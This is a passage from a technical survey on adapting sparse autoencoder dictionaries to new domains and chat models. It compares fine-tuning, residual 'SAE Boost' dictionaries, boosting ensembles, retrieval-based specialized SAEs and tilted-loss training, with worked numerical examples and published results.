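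The generic SAE became less reliable as the images moved away from those in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Reconstruction error rose, and classification from the reconstructed activations became less accurate. Training a new SAE on the tuned model recovered much of the loss. But the new SAE matched both the tuned weights and the new images, so we cannot tell which of the two mattered. Training an SAE on the original CLIP with images from the new domain would help separate their effects.

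The study also introduces a readability score that penalises latents that are active on many unrelated images, because scores based on the strongest activations can be too high when the domain changes. The ratings in the FAST experiment, which used only five passages per latent, have the same weakness.

### Chat dictionaries in public collections

Researchers can sometimes use a dictionary already trained on the tuned model, instead of reusing the base model's or training their own. Kissane and colleagues released their base, chat and fine-tuned SAEs for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The first Gemma Scope mostly covered base models but included some SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

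One main use of its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is studying chat models. It includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and every SAE for a base model has a counterpart for the chat version. The SAEs have from about 16,000 to a million latents, but the widest are available only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that the SAEs were trained with the Matryoshka technique, which requires smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one to work on their own and can reduce feature absorption.

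The chat SAEs start as copies of the base ones. McDougall and colleagues then fine-tuned them on conversations. They took the users' prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and generated the replies with the same Gemma model that each SAE was meant to explain. This matches both the weights and the text to that model. It also follows a suggestion from the refusal experiment that the model's own replies might work better than those from other models.

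According to McDougall and colleagues, starting from the base SAEs made training converge faster and kept sparsity stable. They also cite earlier evidence that moving to a chat model usually doesn't require replacing a large fraction of the latents. Still, even 1% of a dictionary with 262,000 latents would be about 2,600. Fine-tuning the SAEs doesn't add latents, so a concept that matters only in conversations can get its own latent only if an existing one changes meaning.

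## Adding a subject to an existing dictionary

Adding latents avoids this limit. One can leave the general dictionary unchanged and train a second, smaller SAE on domain text to reconstruct what the first one misses. This residual dictionary can give a rare concept its own latent, while every existing latent keeps its meaning and description. Two studies compare this method with fine-tuning, and the better method depends on what the dictionary is for.

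The method assumes that the general dictionary's error contains concepts. O'Neill and colleagues tested this for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text by measuring how well a linear function can predict the error. If it predicts much of the error, the dictionary has probably missed directions it could have represented. Dictionaries trained on clinical text left less error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a smaller share of it was linearly predictable.

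This is encouraging, although missing concepts aren't the only source of predictable error. If an SAE returned exactly 90% of every activation, its error would be a tenth of the activation, and a linear function could predict that error perfectly even though no concept was missing.

### One activation through two dictionaries

Drori (2024), in *domain specific saes*, gives the second SAE the original activation $x$ as its input and the general dictionary's error as its target. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs:

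$$\hat{e}(x) \approx x - \hat{x}_{gen}, \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{x}_{gen} + \hat{e}(x)$$

The L0 of the combination is the sum of the two L0 values, so the extra latents count against it in a fair comparison.

Suppose a concept from chemistry has the direction $c$ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a token's activation consists of 4 units of a grammatical direction, (1, 0, 0), and 3 units of $c$. The activation is then (4, 1.8, 2.4), with a squared length of 25. The general dictionary has latents for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but none with a nonzero third coordinate. Its best reconstruction is (4, 1.8, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 2.4), with a squared length of 5.76.

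A residual dictionary trained on many such errors would learn a latent with the direction (0, 0, 1). If this latent's activation is 2.2, the two dictionaries' outputs add up to (4, 1.8, 2.2), and the squared error falls from 5.76 to 0.04. Three latents are now active, two from the general dictionary and one from the residual dictionary.

However, the new latent's direction is only the part of $c$ that the general dictionary could not rebuild, and its cosine similarity with $c$ is 0.8. The rest of the concept appears as an activation of 1.8 on the second general latent, whose description may have nothing to do with chemistry. An SAE trained from scratch on chemistry could represent the whole concept with a single latent.

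The difference matters when an experimenter tries to remove the concept. Switching off the residual latent and adding the remaining error back changes the activation to (4, 1.8, 0.2), which still extends 1.24 units along $c$, about 41% of the original 3. In a real model, the size of this remainder depends on how much of the new concept the general dictionary already captures.

### Textbooks and Gemma 2B

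Drori started with a general SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2B, an early small model from Google, and adapted it to textbooks on one subject at a time, such as high-school biology or college mathematics. Each subject had between 1 and 10 million tokens. All the SAEs had gated encoders, and Drori compared three ways of using the textbooks:

- Fine-tuning continues to train the general SAE on the textbooks. This SAE has 16 latents for every number in the activation.
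- Training from scratch ignores the general SAE and trains a new one on the textbooks alone, with an eighth of the width.
- The residual dictionary has the same small width, but it works together with the frozen general SAE.

Drori called the third option a specialized SAE. Muhamed, Diab and Smith use the same name for a different method, which fine-tunes a general dictionary on text retrieved for a subject.

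The first test measured how much each method repaired the damage that the general SAE does to the model's predictions:

$$R = \frac{H_{gen} - H_{new}}{H_{gen} - H_{orig}}$$

$H_{gen}$ is the model's loss on the textbooks with the general SAE's reconstruction in place, $H_{new}$ is the loss with the adapted version, and $H_{orig}$ is again the loss of the intact model. If these were 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0, the adapted version would have recovered half of the gap. The usual loss recovered would rise only from 97.8% to 98.9% if the loss with zeros were 12.

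At the same L0, fine-tuning and training from scratch both recovered slightly more than the residual dictionary did. The dictionary trained from scratch did so with one-ninth as many latents as the general and residual dictionaries combined. One likely reason the combination recovered less is that most of its active latents represent directions that suit web text.

The methods ranked differently when Drori examined the latents themselves. On OpenWebText, the typical latent in a residual dictionary was active much less often than the typical latent from either of the other methods, which is desirable if the aim is to find concepts that a general dictionary misses. The fine-tuned latents were active almost exactly as often as those in the original SAE.

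To see whether the latents were new, Drori compared each one's direction with every direction in the general dictionary and recorded the highest cosine similarity. The residual dictionary's latents were the least similar to existing ones. This is partly due to the method, since the general SAE has already removed much of what lies along its own directions. The low frequencies are stronger evidence, because they depend on which text activates a latent.

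The fine-tuned latents closely resembled the originals, especially in the encoder. The encoder determines when a latent is active, so the passages that people read to interpret each latent hardly changed, and the latents kept their old interpretations. Changes to their decoder directions made the reconstruction of physics or biology more accurate, but someone who fine-tuned this SAE to learn how Gemma represents physics would find the same concepts as before.

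Drori and a second rater then compared 100 random latents from the residual dictionary for college mathematics with 100 from the SAE trained from scratch on the same text. They gave each latent a score for how specific it was to mathematics, without knowing which SAE it came from:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unrelated to mathematics | verbs at the end of a sentence |
| 1 | associated with mathematics, but not exclusively | the word "dimension" |
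| 2 | strongly associated with mathematics | base cases in proofs by induction |

The residual latents tended to score higher, and a second comparison on biology textbooks gave a similar result. The raters also marked latents they found especially nice, choosing 22 of 200 from the residual dictionaries and only 7 from the SAEs trained from scratch. One residual latent, for associativity, was never active on the OpenWebText sample.

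These scores measure how specific a latent is to the subject, not how accurately a description predicts its activations. A latent could be active only in mathematical text and still be hard to describe. Specificity is the right measure here because the general dictionary already has latents for common concepts such as verbs. An SAE trained from scratch has to learn these concepts too, which leaves fewer latents for the subject.

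Drori calls the conclusions tentative, since they come from one model and a few subjects, and textbooks are easier to obtain than text about some of the dangers that safety researchers care about. The comparison also leaves out a fourth option that Anthropic was studying at the same time, which is to train a single SAE on a mix of the domain text and the ordinary training text.

### SAE Boost

SAE Boost, which Koriagin and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The second SAE trains on domain text, and its loss is the squared difference between the general SAE's error and its own output:

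$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}_{gen}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{res}\, f_{res}$$

The general SAE has a budget of 50 active latents per token. The residual dictionary adds 1,024 latents and a budget of five.

Unlike an ordinary SAE, the residual dictionary has no decoder bias, so it contributes exactly zero when none of its latents are active, leaving the general SAE's output unchanged. A bias would change every reconstruction, even on web text that activates no residual latents.

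The L0 values suggest that this usually happens. On chemistry text, the average number of active latents rose from 47 to 52, so the residual dictionary used its full budget of five. On general text, the average stayed at 50. It would have risen to 55 if the encoder had to activate five latents on every token, so the design must allow some tokens fewer latents than others, as BatchTopK does.

Koriagin and colleagues compared SAE Boost with three other ways of adapting the same general SAE. Full fine-tuning trains all of the SAE's weights on the domain text. Extending the SAE adds new latents to it, whereas SAE Boost puts them in a separate network. Stitching inserts latents from another SAE.

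| Subject | Method | Explained variance on the subject | L0 on the subject | Explained variance on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | No adaptation | 0.571 | 47 | 0.719 |
| Chemistry | SAE Boost | 0.716 | 52 | 0.719 |
| Chemistry | Extended SAE | 0.726 | 56 | 0.714 |
| Chemistry | Stitching | 0.590 | 49 | 0.715 |
| Chemistry | Full fine-tuning | 0.837 | 50 | 0.448 |
| Russian | No adaptation | 0.455 | 57 | 0.720 |
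| Russian | SAE Boost | 0.725 | 62 | 0.719 |
| Russian | Extended SAE | 0.741 | 71 | 0.708 |
| Russian | Stitching | 0.505 | 60 | 0.702 |
| Russian | Full fine-tuning | 0.829 | 50 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | SAE Boost | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 |
| UN debates | Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 50 | 0.515 |

SAE Boost raised performance on chemistry and Russian to roughly the level of general text, while barely reducing performance on general text. It used five more active latents per token, too few for the higher L0 to explain much of the improvement.

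The gains were largest for languages that the general SAE handled worst. On Japanese, explained variance doubled from 0.348 to 0.695, while on Dutch it rose from 0.568 to 0.744. It is a little surprising that 1,024 latents can do so much for an entire language, and the improvement may not consist mainly of new concepts. The average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[e] \rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e - \mathbb{E}[e] \rVert_2^2$$

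The first part is an error that the general SAE makes on every token of the new text. A single latent that is active on all Japanese tokens could remove this error and raise the explained variance without identifying anything more specific than the language. Adding the average error to every reconstruction would be a simple baseline for measuring how much of the gain comes from removing this error.

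The evidence of new concepts is better for chemistry. Koriagin and colleagues had a language model describe all 1,024 residual latents, and tested the descriptions on chemistry text. They did the same for 1,024 random latents of the general SAE, using educational web pages. They used a detection test like the one in SAEBench and a fuzzing test, in which a model judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

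| Latents | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Residual dictionary | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The scores varied a good deal between latents, with a standard deviation of 0.16 or 0.17 for detection. But with over 1,000 latents in each group, a difference of 0.08 is far too large to be due to sampling error. The two groups were scored on different text, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Chemistry passages resemble one another more than random web pages do, which if anything should make the right ones harder to pick out.

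The researchers also chose five residual latents and looked up the three most similar latents in the general SAE for each. The closest matches to a latent for oxygen in chemical contexts were about numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. These are so remote that the general SAE probably had no single latent for oxygen, though it might represent oxygen through a combination of latents, none of which resembles the new one. A latent for energy values in chemistry had closer matches, including one for chemical reactions. Five chosen examples can't show how common new concepts are among the residual latents.

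### Accuracy in the subject and forgetting elsewhere

Koriagin and colleagues claim that SAE Boost has the best domain performance, but full fine-tuning did better in their own results. On UN debates, full fine-tuning reached a higher explained variance than SAE Boost (0.850 against 0.774) with fewer active latents per token (50 against 61). Its lead was even larger on chemistry and Russian.

Increasing the residual dictionary's budget did not close the gap. The researchers tried budgets of 10, 20 and 50 latents. The largest raised the total on UN debates to 106 active latents, more than twice as many as fine-tuning used, but the explained variance reached only 0.798. The frozen general SAE seems to be the limitation, because most of the active latents still represent directions it learned from other text, whereas fine-tuning can adjust every latent.

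Extended SAEs also did slightly better than SAE Boost on the added subject, though with more active latents. On UN debates, five extra active latents per token improved SAE Boost by 0.007. If the same holds for chemistry, the extended SAE's four extra active latents would account for much of the 0.010 difference between the methods there. With the same number of active latents, the two might perform almost equally well on the subject, and SAE Boost reduces performance on general text less.

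Full fine-tuning made the SAE much worse at reconstructing general text, a kind of loss that machine learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After training on UN debates, the SAE's explained variance on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.515. After training on chemistry, it fell to 0.448, even though the SAE used 95 latents per token on general text instead of 50.

Forgetting is unsurprising because the fine-tuning loss depends only on the domain text, so accuracy on other text can fall without raising the loss. A latent that is never active on chemistry text keeps its decoder direction, but latents for grammar and punctuation are active on both kinds of text, and training adjusts them to suit chemistry. The decoder's bias is added to every reconstruction, so changing it also affects all other text.

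Drori's fine-tuned SAEs seem to have forgotten much less. Their latents were active on web text about as often as before, and their encoders had hardly changed, though Drori did not measure how well they reconstructed web text. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Drori used at most 10 million tokens per subject. If so, the old latents keep their meanings when the SAE is fine-tuned on little text, but the dictionary becomes unsuitable for general use as the amount grows. Mixing some web text into the training data might prevent much of the damage.

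For someone who studies only one subject, forgetting does no harm, and full fine-tuning is the better choice on these measures. They can also keep a copy of the original SAE for everything else. The same dictionary needs to retain general coverage only when both kinds of text occur together, as when a user's ordinary question to a chat model turns to chemistry halfway through, or when researchers want to describe behaviour in several subjects with the same latents.

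Explained variance is a poor measure of which method reveals more concepts. The readability tests for SAE Boost compared its latents with those of the original SAE, not the fine-tuned one. In Drori's experiments, fine-tuning recovered more of the loss but produced no latents with new interpretations. Fine-tuning on more text may do better because the encoder could change more, but the latents' old descriptions would then no longer be reliable.

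### How much text a residual dictionary needs

A residual dictionary can itself damage performance on general text if its latents are active there when they shouldn't be. Adding its output changes the squared error to

$$\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2 = \lVert e \rVert_2^2 - 2\,e \cdot \hat{e} + \lVert \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Adding the output $\hat{e}$ reduces the squared error only if $2\,e \cdot \hat{e}$ is greater than $\lVert \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$, so an output in a random direction nearly always increases it. Even an output in the same direction as the error $e$ increases it if the output is more than twice as long as $e$. In the chemistry example, suppose the general SAE leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.3) on some token of a web page. If the residual latent has an activation of 1 there, the error becomes (0, 0, −0.7), and the squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.49.

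Koriagin and colleagues found that residual dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, while the change was less than 1% beyond 200 million tokens. Elsewhere they describe 50 million tokens as sufficient, so the exact requirement is uncertain. They recommend checking performance on general text throughout training, and advise against stopping as soon as performance on the new subject looks good.

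All these thresholds are well above the 1 to 10 million tokens in Drori's textbook collections. By this standard, Drori's residual dictionaries were undertrained, although they used a different encoder and a smaller model. They still produced rare and specific latents, so a residual dictionary may be useful for finding concepts before it is safe to apply to all text. A researcher could also apply it only to passages from the relevant subject.

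The need for text is an obstacle where a residual dictionary would be most valuable. A hundred million tokens of chemistry or Russian are easy to find, but there may not be that much text on a narrow topic such as deception by AI systems. Drori suggests generating text with a language model, although the dictionary would then learn what the generated text contains.

### Several subjects at once

Because each residual dictionary is separate from the general SAE, researchers can attach several and remove any of them later. Koriagin and colleagues attached dictionaries for chemistry, Russian and UN debates to the same general SAE. On general text, explained variance fell from 0.719 to about 0.712, with two more active latents per token. Explained variance was 0.711 on chemistry and 0.714 on Russian, compared with 0.716 and 0.725 when only the dictionary for that subject was attached.

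An extended SAE for all three subjects was about as accurate on each subject as the combination of residual dictionaries, but it needed more active latents. On Russian text it used 81 per token, compared with 66 for the combination. Its performance on general text also dropped more.

The losses were small, but chemistry, Russian and UN debates have little in common. Each residual dictionary trains separately to correct the general SAE's whole error, so two of them may correct the same error twice. If both were to rebuild $e$ perfectly on some token, the combination would leave

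$$e - (e + e) = -e$$

which is as large as the error with no residual dictionary at all. Text about drugs would be a harder test, because dictionaries for chemistry and medicine might both be active on it.

### Repeated rounds of residual training

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, describe SAE Boost as a single correction step and repeat the step several times. Their paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. In their version, which they call boosting, each new SAE trains on what all the earlier ones have left out:

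$$e_1 = x, \qquad e_j = x - \sum_{l=1}^{j-1} g_l(e_l)$$

Here $g_l$ is the $l$-th SAE, which takes the error left by the earlier SAEs as its input. In Drori's method, the second SAE takes the original activation instead.

Gadgil and colleagues used the same broad text, the Pile, in every round, so their experiments don't add a subject. They did test whether residual training is better than training a wider SAE, by comparing eight boosted SAEs with one expanded SAE that had the same total number of latents and comparable sparsity. Stability in this table is the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its closest match in another training run.

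| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Expanded | 0.987 | 0.204 |
| Pythia-160M | Boosted | 0.998 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Expanded | 0.948 | 0.268 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Boosted | 0.995 | 0.583 |

Boosting was better on both measures, and automated readability scores were about the same or higher. The result supports residual training as a way to extend a dictionary. However, a second SAE can evidently reduce the error substantially without any text from a new subject, so some of SAE Boost's improvement on chemistry may come from a second attempt at encoding the activation rather than from the chemistry text.

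Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that training data coverage and encoder accuracy need separate comparisons. For SAE Boost, one could train a residual dictionary of 1,024 latents on web text and test it on chemistry. Any gain SAE Boost showed over that dictionary would be due to the choice of training text.

The later rounds also produced narrower latents. In Pythia-160M, the first SAE had a latent for words associated with programming, and the last had one for specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". Gadgil and colleagues warn that such latents can be too specific to detect a broad concept. When they classified news articles by topic, the boosted SAEs were 76% accurate with the single best latent and 80% accurate with the best two. A dictionary built in rounds may therefore describe a subject in great detail while dividing its main concepts among several latents.

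*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models, then freezes it and adds another model by training only an encoder, a decoder and biases for that model. The shared latents keep their descriptions, as they do when a residual dictionary adds a subject, but the method adds no new latents.

Gadgil and colleagues suggest combining SAEs trained on different subjects as a next step. If each new residual dictionary were trained on the error left by the general SAE and all earlier residual dictionaries, two dictionaries would be less likely to correct the same error. But the order of the subjects would then matter, and removing an early dictionary would change the errors that the later ones had learned to correct.

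## Retrieved text and training for rare concepts

A large web corpus contains text on most narrow subjects, so researchers may be able to find it instead of generating it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2025) search such a corpus for text that resembles a small sample of text on a subject, then fine-tune a general dictionary on the results to produce what they call a specialized SAE (SSAE). Unlike a residual dictionary, an SSAE adds no latents, so it can represent something new only if existing latents change. They also test a training loss that gives more weight to text the SAE reconstructs badly.

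### Searching a corpus from a seed

The method starts with a seed, a small amount of text on the subject. The search for related text should ideally cover the language model's own pretraining corpus, because the model learned its concepts there. For Gemma 2B, Muhamed and colleagues searched OpenWebText, which the general SAE was also trained on, so retrieval mainly changed how often the SAE encountered a concept, which is what should matter according to the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet.

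They compared three ways of choosing passages:

- BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the seed. Rare words count for more than common ones, and the score allows for repetition and document length.
- Dense retrieval uses a neural network, here one called Contriever, to turn each passage into a vector. It returns the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the seed's, so it can find relevant text that uses different words.
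- TracIn reranking estimates how much training on a passage would improve the SAE's loss on the seed. It starts from the best 1% of the corpus according to BM25 or dense retrieval.

For a passage $z$ and a seed $z'$, the TracIn score is the dot product of two gradients of the SAE's loss:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

This follows from how gradient descent works. A training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes the SAE's weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, so it changes the loss on the seed by about

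$$\Delta L(z') \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

If the gradients were (2, 1) and (1, 3), the score would be 5, and a step of size 0.01 would reduce the seed's loss by about 0.05. BM25 and dense retrieval select text that resembles the seed, whereas TracIn selects text that has a similar effect on this particular SAE. A passage that the SAE already reconstructs well has a small gradient, so it usually gets a low score.

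Muhamed and colleagues estimate that indexing the corpus for dense retrieval costs about $5 and takes about two hours on one GPU, while training a new Gemma 2B SAE costs roughly $200 and takes three to four days. They also point out that WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions for measuring dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to develop. The comparison with WMDP is a little unfair, because a test written by experts has to meet a much higher standard than training text for an SAE.

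### Physics from 9,200 tokens

The main experiment used a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers, which each search method expanded to 13.9 million tokens of web text. The general dictionary had 16,384 latents and a ReLU encoder, and took its input from layer 12 of Gemma 2B. Fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps with batches of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.1 million tokens in total, so each SSAE apparently trained on less than a third of the retrieved text.

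The baseline was the same dictionary fine-tuned on OpenWebText as a whole, which is a good control because any advantage of the SSAEs must come from the choice of text and not the extra training.

Muhamed and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's next-token loss, with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the model's original activations. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. They trained SAEs with eight sparsity penalties and three random seeds, and compared their perplexity curves across L0 values from 60 to 140. One test used 4.8 million tokens of physics papers, the same kind of text as the seed data. The other used 700,000 tokens of physics questions, explanations and worked problems, to check whether the SAE had learned physics or only the format of a paper.

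On physics papers, TracIn reranking did best, whichever search supplied the candidates. Dense retrieval alone came next, then BM25, then the baseline. The differences were modest. Judging by the scale of the published plots, no method reduced perplexity by as much as 15% relative to the baseline, and a 10% reduction lowers the loss by only about 0.1.

Dense retrieval still did better than BM25 on the questions and explanations, where SSAEs trained on text retrieved by BM25 did much worse than they had on papers. This may be because BM25 searches for shared words, so it finds text with the vocabulary of research papers and misses physics written in plainer language. Dense retrieval alone seems the sensible default, since it worked on both tests and was nearly as good as reranking.

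Muhamed and colleagues also fine-tuned the SAE on the seed alone, going over it many times (about 445 times for its 9,200 tokens, if training ran for the same 1,000 steps). This improved the results on papers but worsened them on the other test, which suggests that the SAE had adapted to the structure of the seed.

An experiment on toxic language gave similar results. The searches expanded a seed of 4,072 tokens to 5.25 million. Reranking the results of dense retrieval again worked best. A reranker can only choose among the passages the first search found, and this time reranking BM25's results worked worse than dense retrieval alone.

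The same limit applies to the seed. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a seed containing only common terms such as "energy" and "force" could miss the rarer concepts of physics. This complicates the method's main purpose, because someone looking for unknown gaps in a dictionary can't be sure that the seed resembles the text that would fill them.

### Predicted tokens in place of concepts

Rare concepts barely affect perplexity, so Muhamed and colleagues also used a more direct test based on the logit lens. This method multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are those the latent would promote if its direction affected the output directly. A token counted as covered if it was among the top ten for at least one latent.

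At an L0 of about 100, the SSAE trained with dense retrieval covered a significantly larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than the baseline did. Many of these tokens were physics terms. The result was similar for toxic language. These results are the main evidence that fine-tuning on retrieved text helps with rare concepts.

However, a token is a poor substitute for a concept. A rare token may be a fragment of a name, and a rare concept in physics may be named by a common word, such as "spin" or "charge". Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test also assumes a latent's top tokens reveal its meaning. A latent for oxygen in chemistry might activate on "oxygen" and promote "atoms". The assumption is riskier in the middle of a model, where later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output.

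The test is also very sensitive to small changes in a latent's direction. Suppose a latent has the direction (1, 0), and the model scores two tokens by the dot products of that direction with (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.6). The first token scores higher, at 1 to 0.95. If fine-tuning turns the latent slightly, to (0.995, 0.1), the second token scores higher, at 1.005 to 0.995, although the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.995. The second token now counts as covered, even if the latent is active on the same passages as before.

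A better test would use labelled passages about rare physics concepts and measure the F1 score of the best latent for each concept before and after fine-tuning.

### Tilted empirical risk

Even in a collection of physics text, some concepts are much rarer than others. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average with the tilted empirical risk:

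$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

$L_i$ is the SAE's loss on the $i$-th of $N$ examples in a batch, and $t$ is the tilt. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the tilted risk at $t = 0$ as the ordinary average of the losses. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the tilted risk increases with $t$.

Suppose four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2. With a tilt of 1, the risk is

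$$\log\left(\frac{3e + e^5}{4}\right) = \log(39.1) \approx 3.67$$

With a very large tilt, it approaches 5, the largest of the four. Differentiating the formula shows how training changes. Each example's gradient gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{t L_j}}$$

| Tilt | Tilted risk | Weight on the worst token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 1 | 3.67 | 95% |
| 10 | 4.86 | almost 100% |

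Now suppose the SAE has one more latent available. Using it for a common concept would reduce the three small losses to 0.5 each, while using it for a rare one would reduce the large loss to 4. The common concept gives the lower average loss, 1.625 compared with 1.75. With a tilt of 1, the rare concept gives a much lower risk, 2.75 compared with 3.65. The tilt might also make an SAE less likely to use many narrow latents for one common shape, the risk that Michaud and colleagues described.

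Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion in their experiments, far larger than 1. At a tilt of 500, an example whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 148 times the weight. If the formula applies to individual tokens, each training step depends almost entirely on the one or few tokens with the highest loss in the batch, and 1,000 steps may draw on little more than 1,000 tokens.

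Examples with a high loss also don't always contain rare concepts. The opening markers and line breaks with very long activations in Mistral would dominate a tilted loss if the SAE reconstructed them badly, although their meaning is neither rare nor interesting. A weak concept such as refusal adds little to the error even where it occurs, so the tilt may not help with it. For data with noisy outliers, researchers use a negative tilt, which gives the examples with the highest loss less weight. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) studies robustness with a negative tilt. With a tilt of −1, the four losses above give a risk of only 1.28.

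### What tilting gains and costs

Muhamed and colleagues first tested tilting on a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They trained two SAEs from scratch, one with the ordinary loss and one with a tilt of one billion. Each had only 64 latents, with an average of 16 active per token.

The tilted SAE reconstructed rare tokens better than the ordinary SAE and had a lower maximum error, but its average error was slightly higher. Its directions were also more spread out, with 40 principal components needed to account for their variation, compared with 21 for the ordinary SAE. Some of its latents were very broad, such as one that responded to nearly everything typical of a children's story. Others were very narrow, such as one that responded to the word "an" where it introduces something new. Muhamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how varied each latent's examples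 were, from 1 to 100. These ratings are only a rough guide, because the latent for "an" got 65, not far below the 85 for the children's story latent.

Tilting also reduces fine control, according to Muhamed and colleagues. In their account, latents trained with the tilted loss miss fewer rare concepts than those trained with the ordinary loss, but they are broader, so switching one off would affect more than the intended concept. This is plausible, but they never tried to control a model with a tilted SAE, so the size of the effect is unknown.

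Muhamed and colleagues then fine-tuned the Gemma dictionary with the tilted loss on the retrieved physics text. After this, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens the latents covered. But the researchers scaled each SAE's curve to end at 1, so this share could grow because the SAE covered more rare tokens or because it covered fewer common ones. The tilted SSAEs had about the same perplexity as those trained with the ordinary loss when L0 was between 85 and 100, or between 100 and 140 for toxic language, and worse perplexity outside these ranges.

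Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested interpretability by describing each latent and then trying to identify which passages activated it, from a set of five active and five inactive ones. Always answering "active" would give an F1 score of 0.67, so only scores well above that suggest a latent is interpretable. The SSAEs trained with the ordinary loss had lower perplexity than the baseline but were no more interpretable. Only the SSAEs trained with the tilted loss scored higher on the test.

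Muhamed and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning produces fine-grained latents, which are harder to describe, whereas tilting produces coarser ones. If so, the tilted SSAEs scored well because their latents were broad. Broad latents are useful for flagging text that may contain something unusual, but less so for explaining a behaviour, because a latent for one specific concept is more informative than one for technical writing in general.

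They also offer a mathematical argument that tilting makes latents more readable, because it allows a shorter description of which latents are active. If a latent is active with probability $p$, recording whether it is active takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits per example. In the numerical illustration that Muhamed and colleagues gave in their 2024 preprint, tilting raises $p$ from 0.10 to 0.12 on 900 common examples and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on 100 rare ones. They calculate a saving of 25.2 bits per latent. But they put the extra cost of each common example at 0.031 bits, and the correct figure is 0.060. With that correction, the saving of 53.1 bits on the rare examples is smaller than the extra 54.3 bits on the common ones, so tilting makes the description slightly longer. Other probabilities would give a saving, but these are assumptions and not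 measurements, so the argument adds little to the experiments.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Bias in Bios is a collection of short professional biographies that researchers use to study gender bias. In this test, a classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The aim was to remove the classifier's reliance on gender. Muhamed and colleagues then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

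The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M. To correct it, they used a method called SHIFT, from Marks and colleagues:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's answer.
2. Decide which of these latents are irrelevant to the person's profession.
3. Switch those latents off.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the original data with the latents still off.

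The general dictionaries had 32,768 latents each and covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. For the SSAEs, Muhamed and colleagues used dense retrieval, starting from five biographies, to find 8 million tokens in the Pile, and fine-tuned all the dictionaries on this text with the ordinary loss. They also cut the general dictionaries to their first 4,096 latents, to imitate a dictionary that lacks many of the relevant concepts, and fine-tuned a copy of these narrow dictionaries on the same text.

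The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in percent. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Dictionary | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | – |
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
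| SSAE | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, narrow | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| SSAE, narrow | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

Before retraining, the SSAEs raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%, the paper's main result. After retraining, the gap shrank to half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Retraining uses only the original biased data and adjusts a single linear classifier, so there is little reason to skip it.

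Gender accuracy was already nearly the same for both full-width dictionaries before retraining, at 54.0% and 53.4%, so the general dictionary had removed almost as much of the influence of gender as the task-specific one. The general dictionary's edits probably also disturbed information about professions, and the retrained classifier could adapt to that.

Muhamed and colleagues attribute the SSAEs' advantage to having more latents relevant to the task. On this task, 908 latents in the SSAEs were active above a small threshold, compared with 602 in the general dictionaries, and some of the additional latents responded to gendered pronouns, names or professions. However, the comparison doesn't match the dictionaries by L0, so some of the increase may come from a less sparse code.

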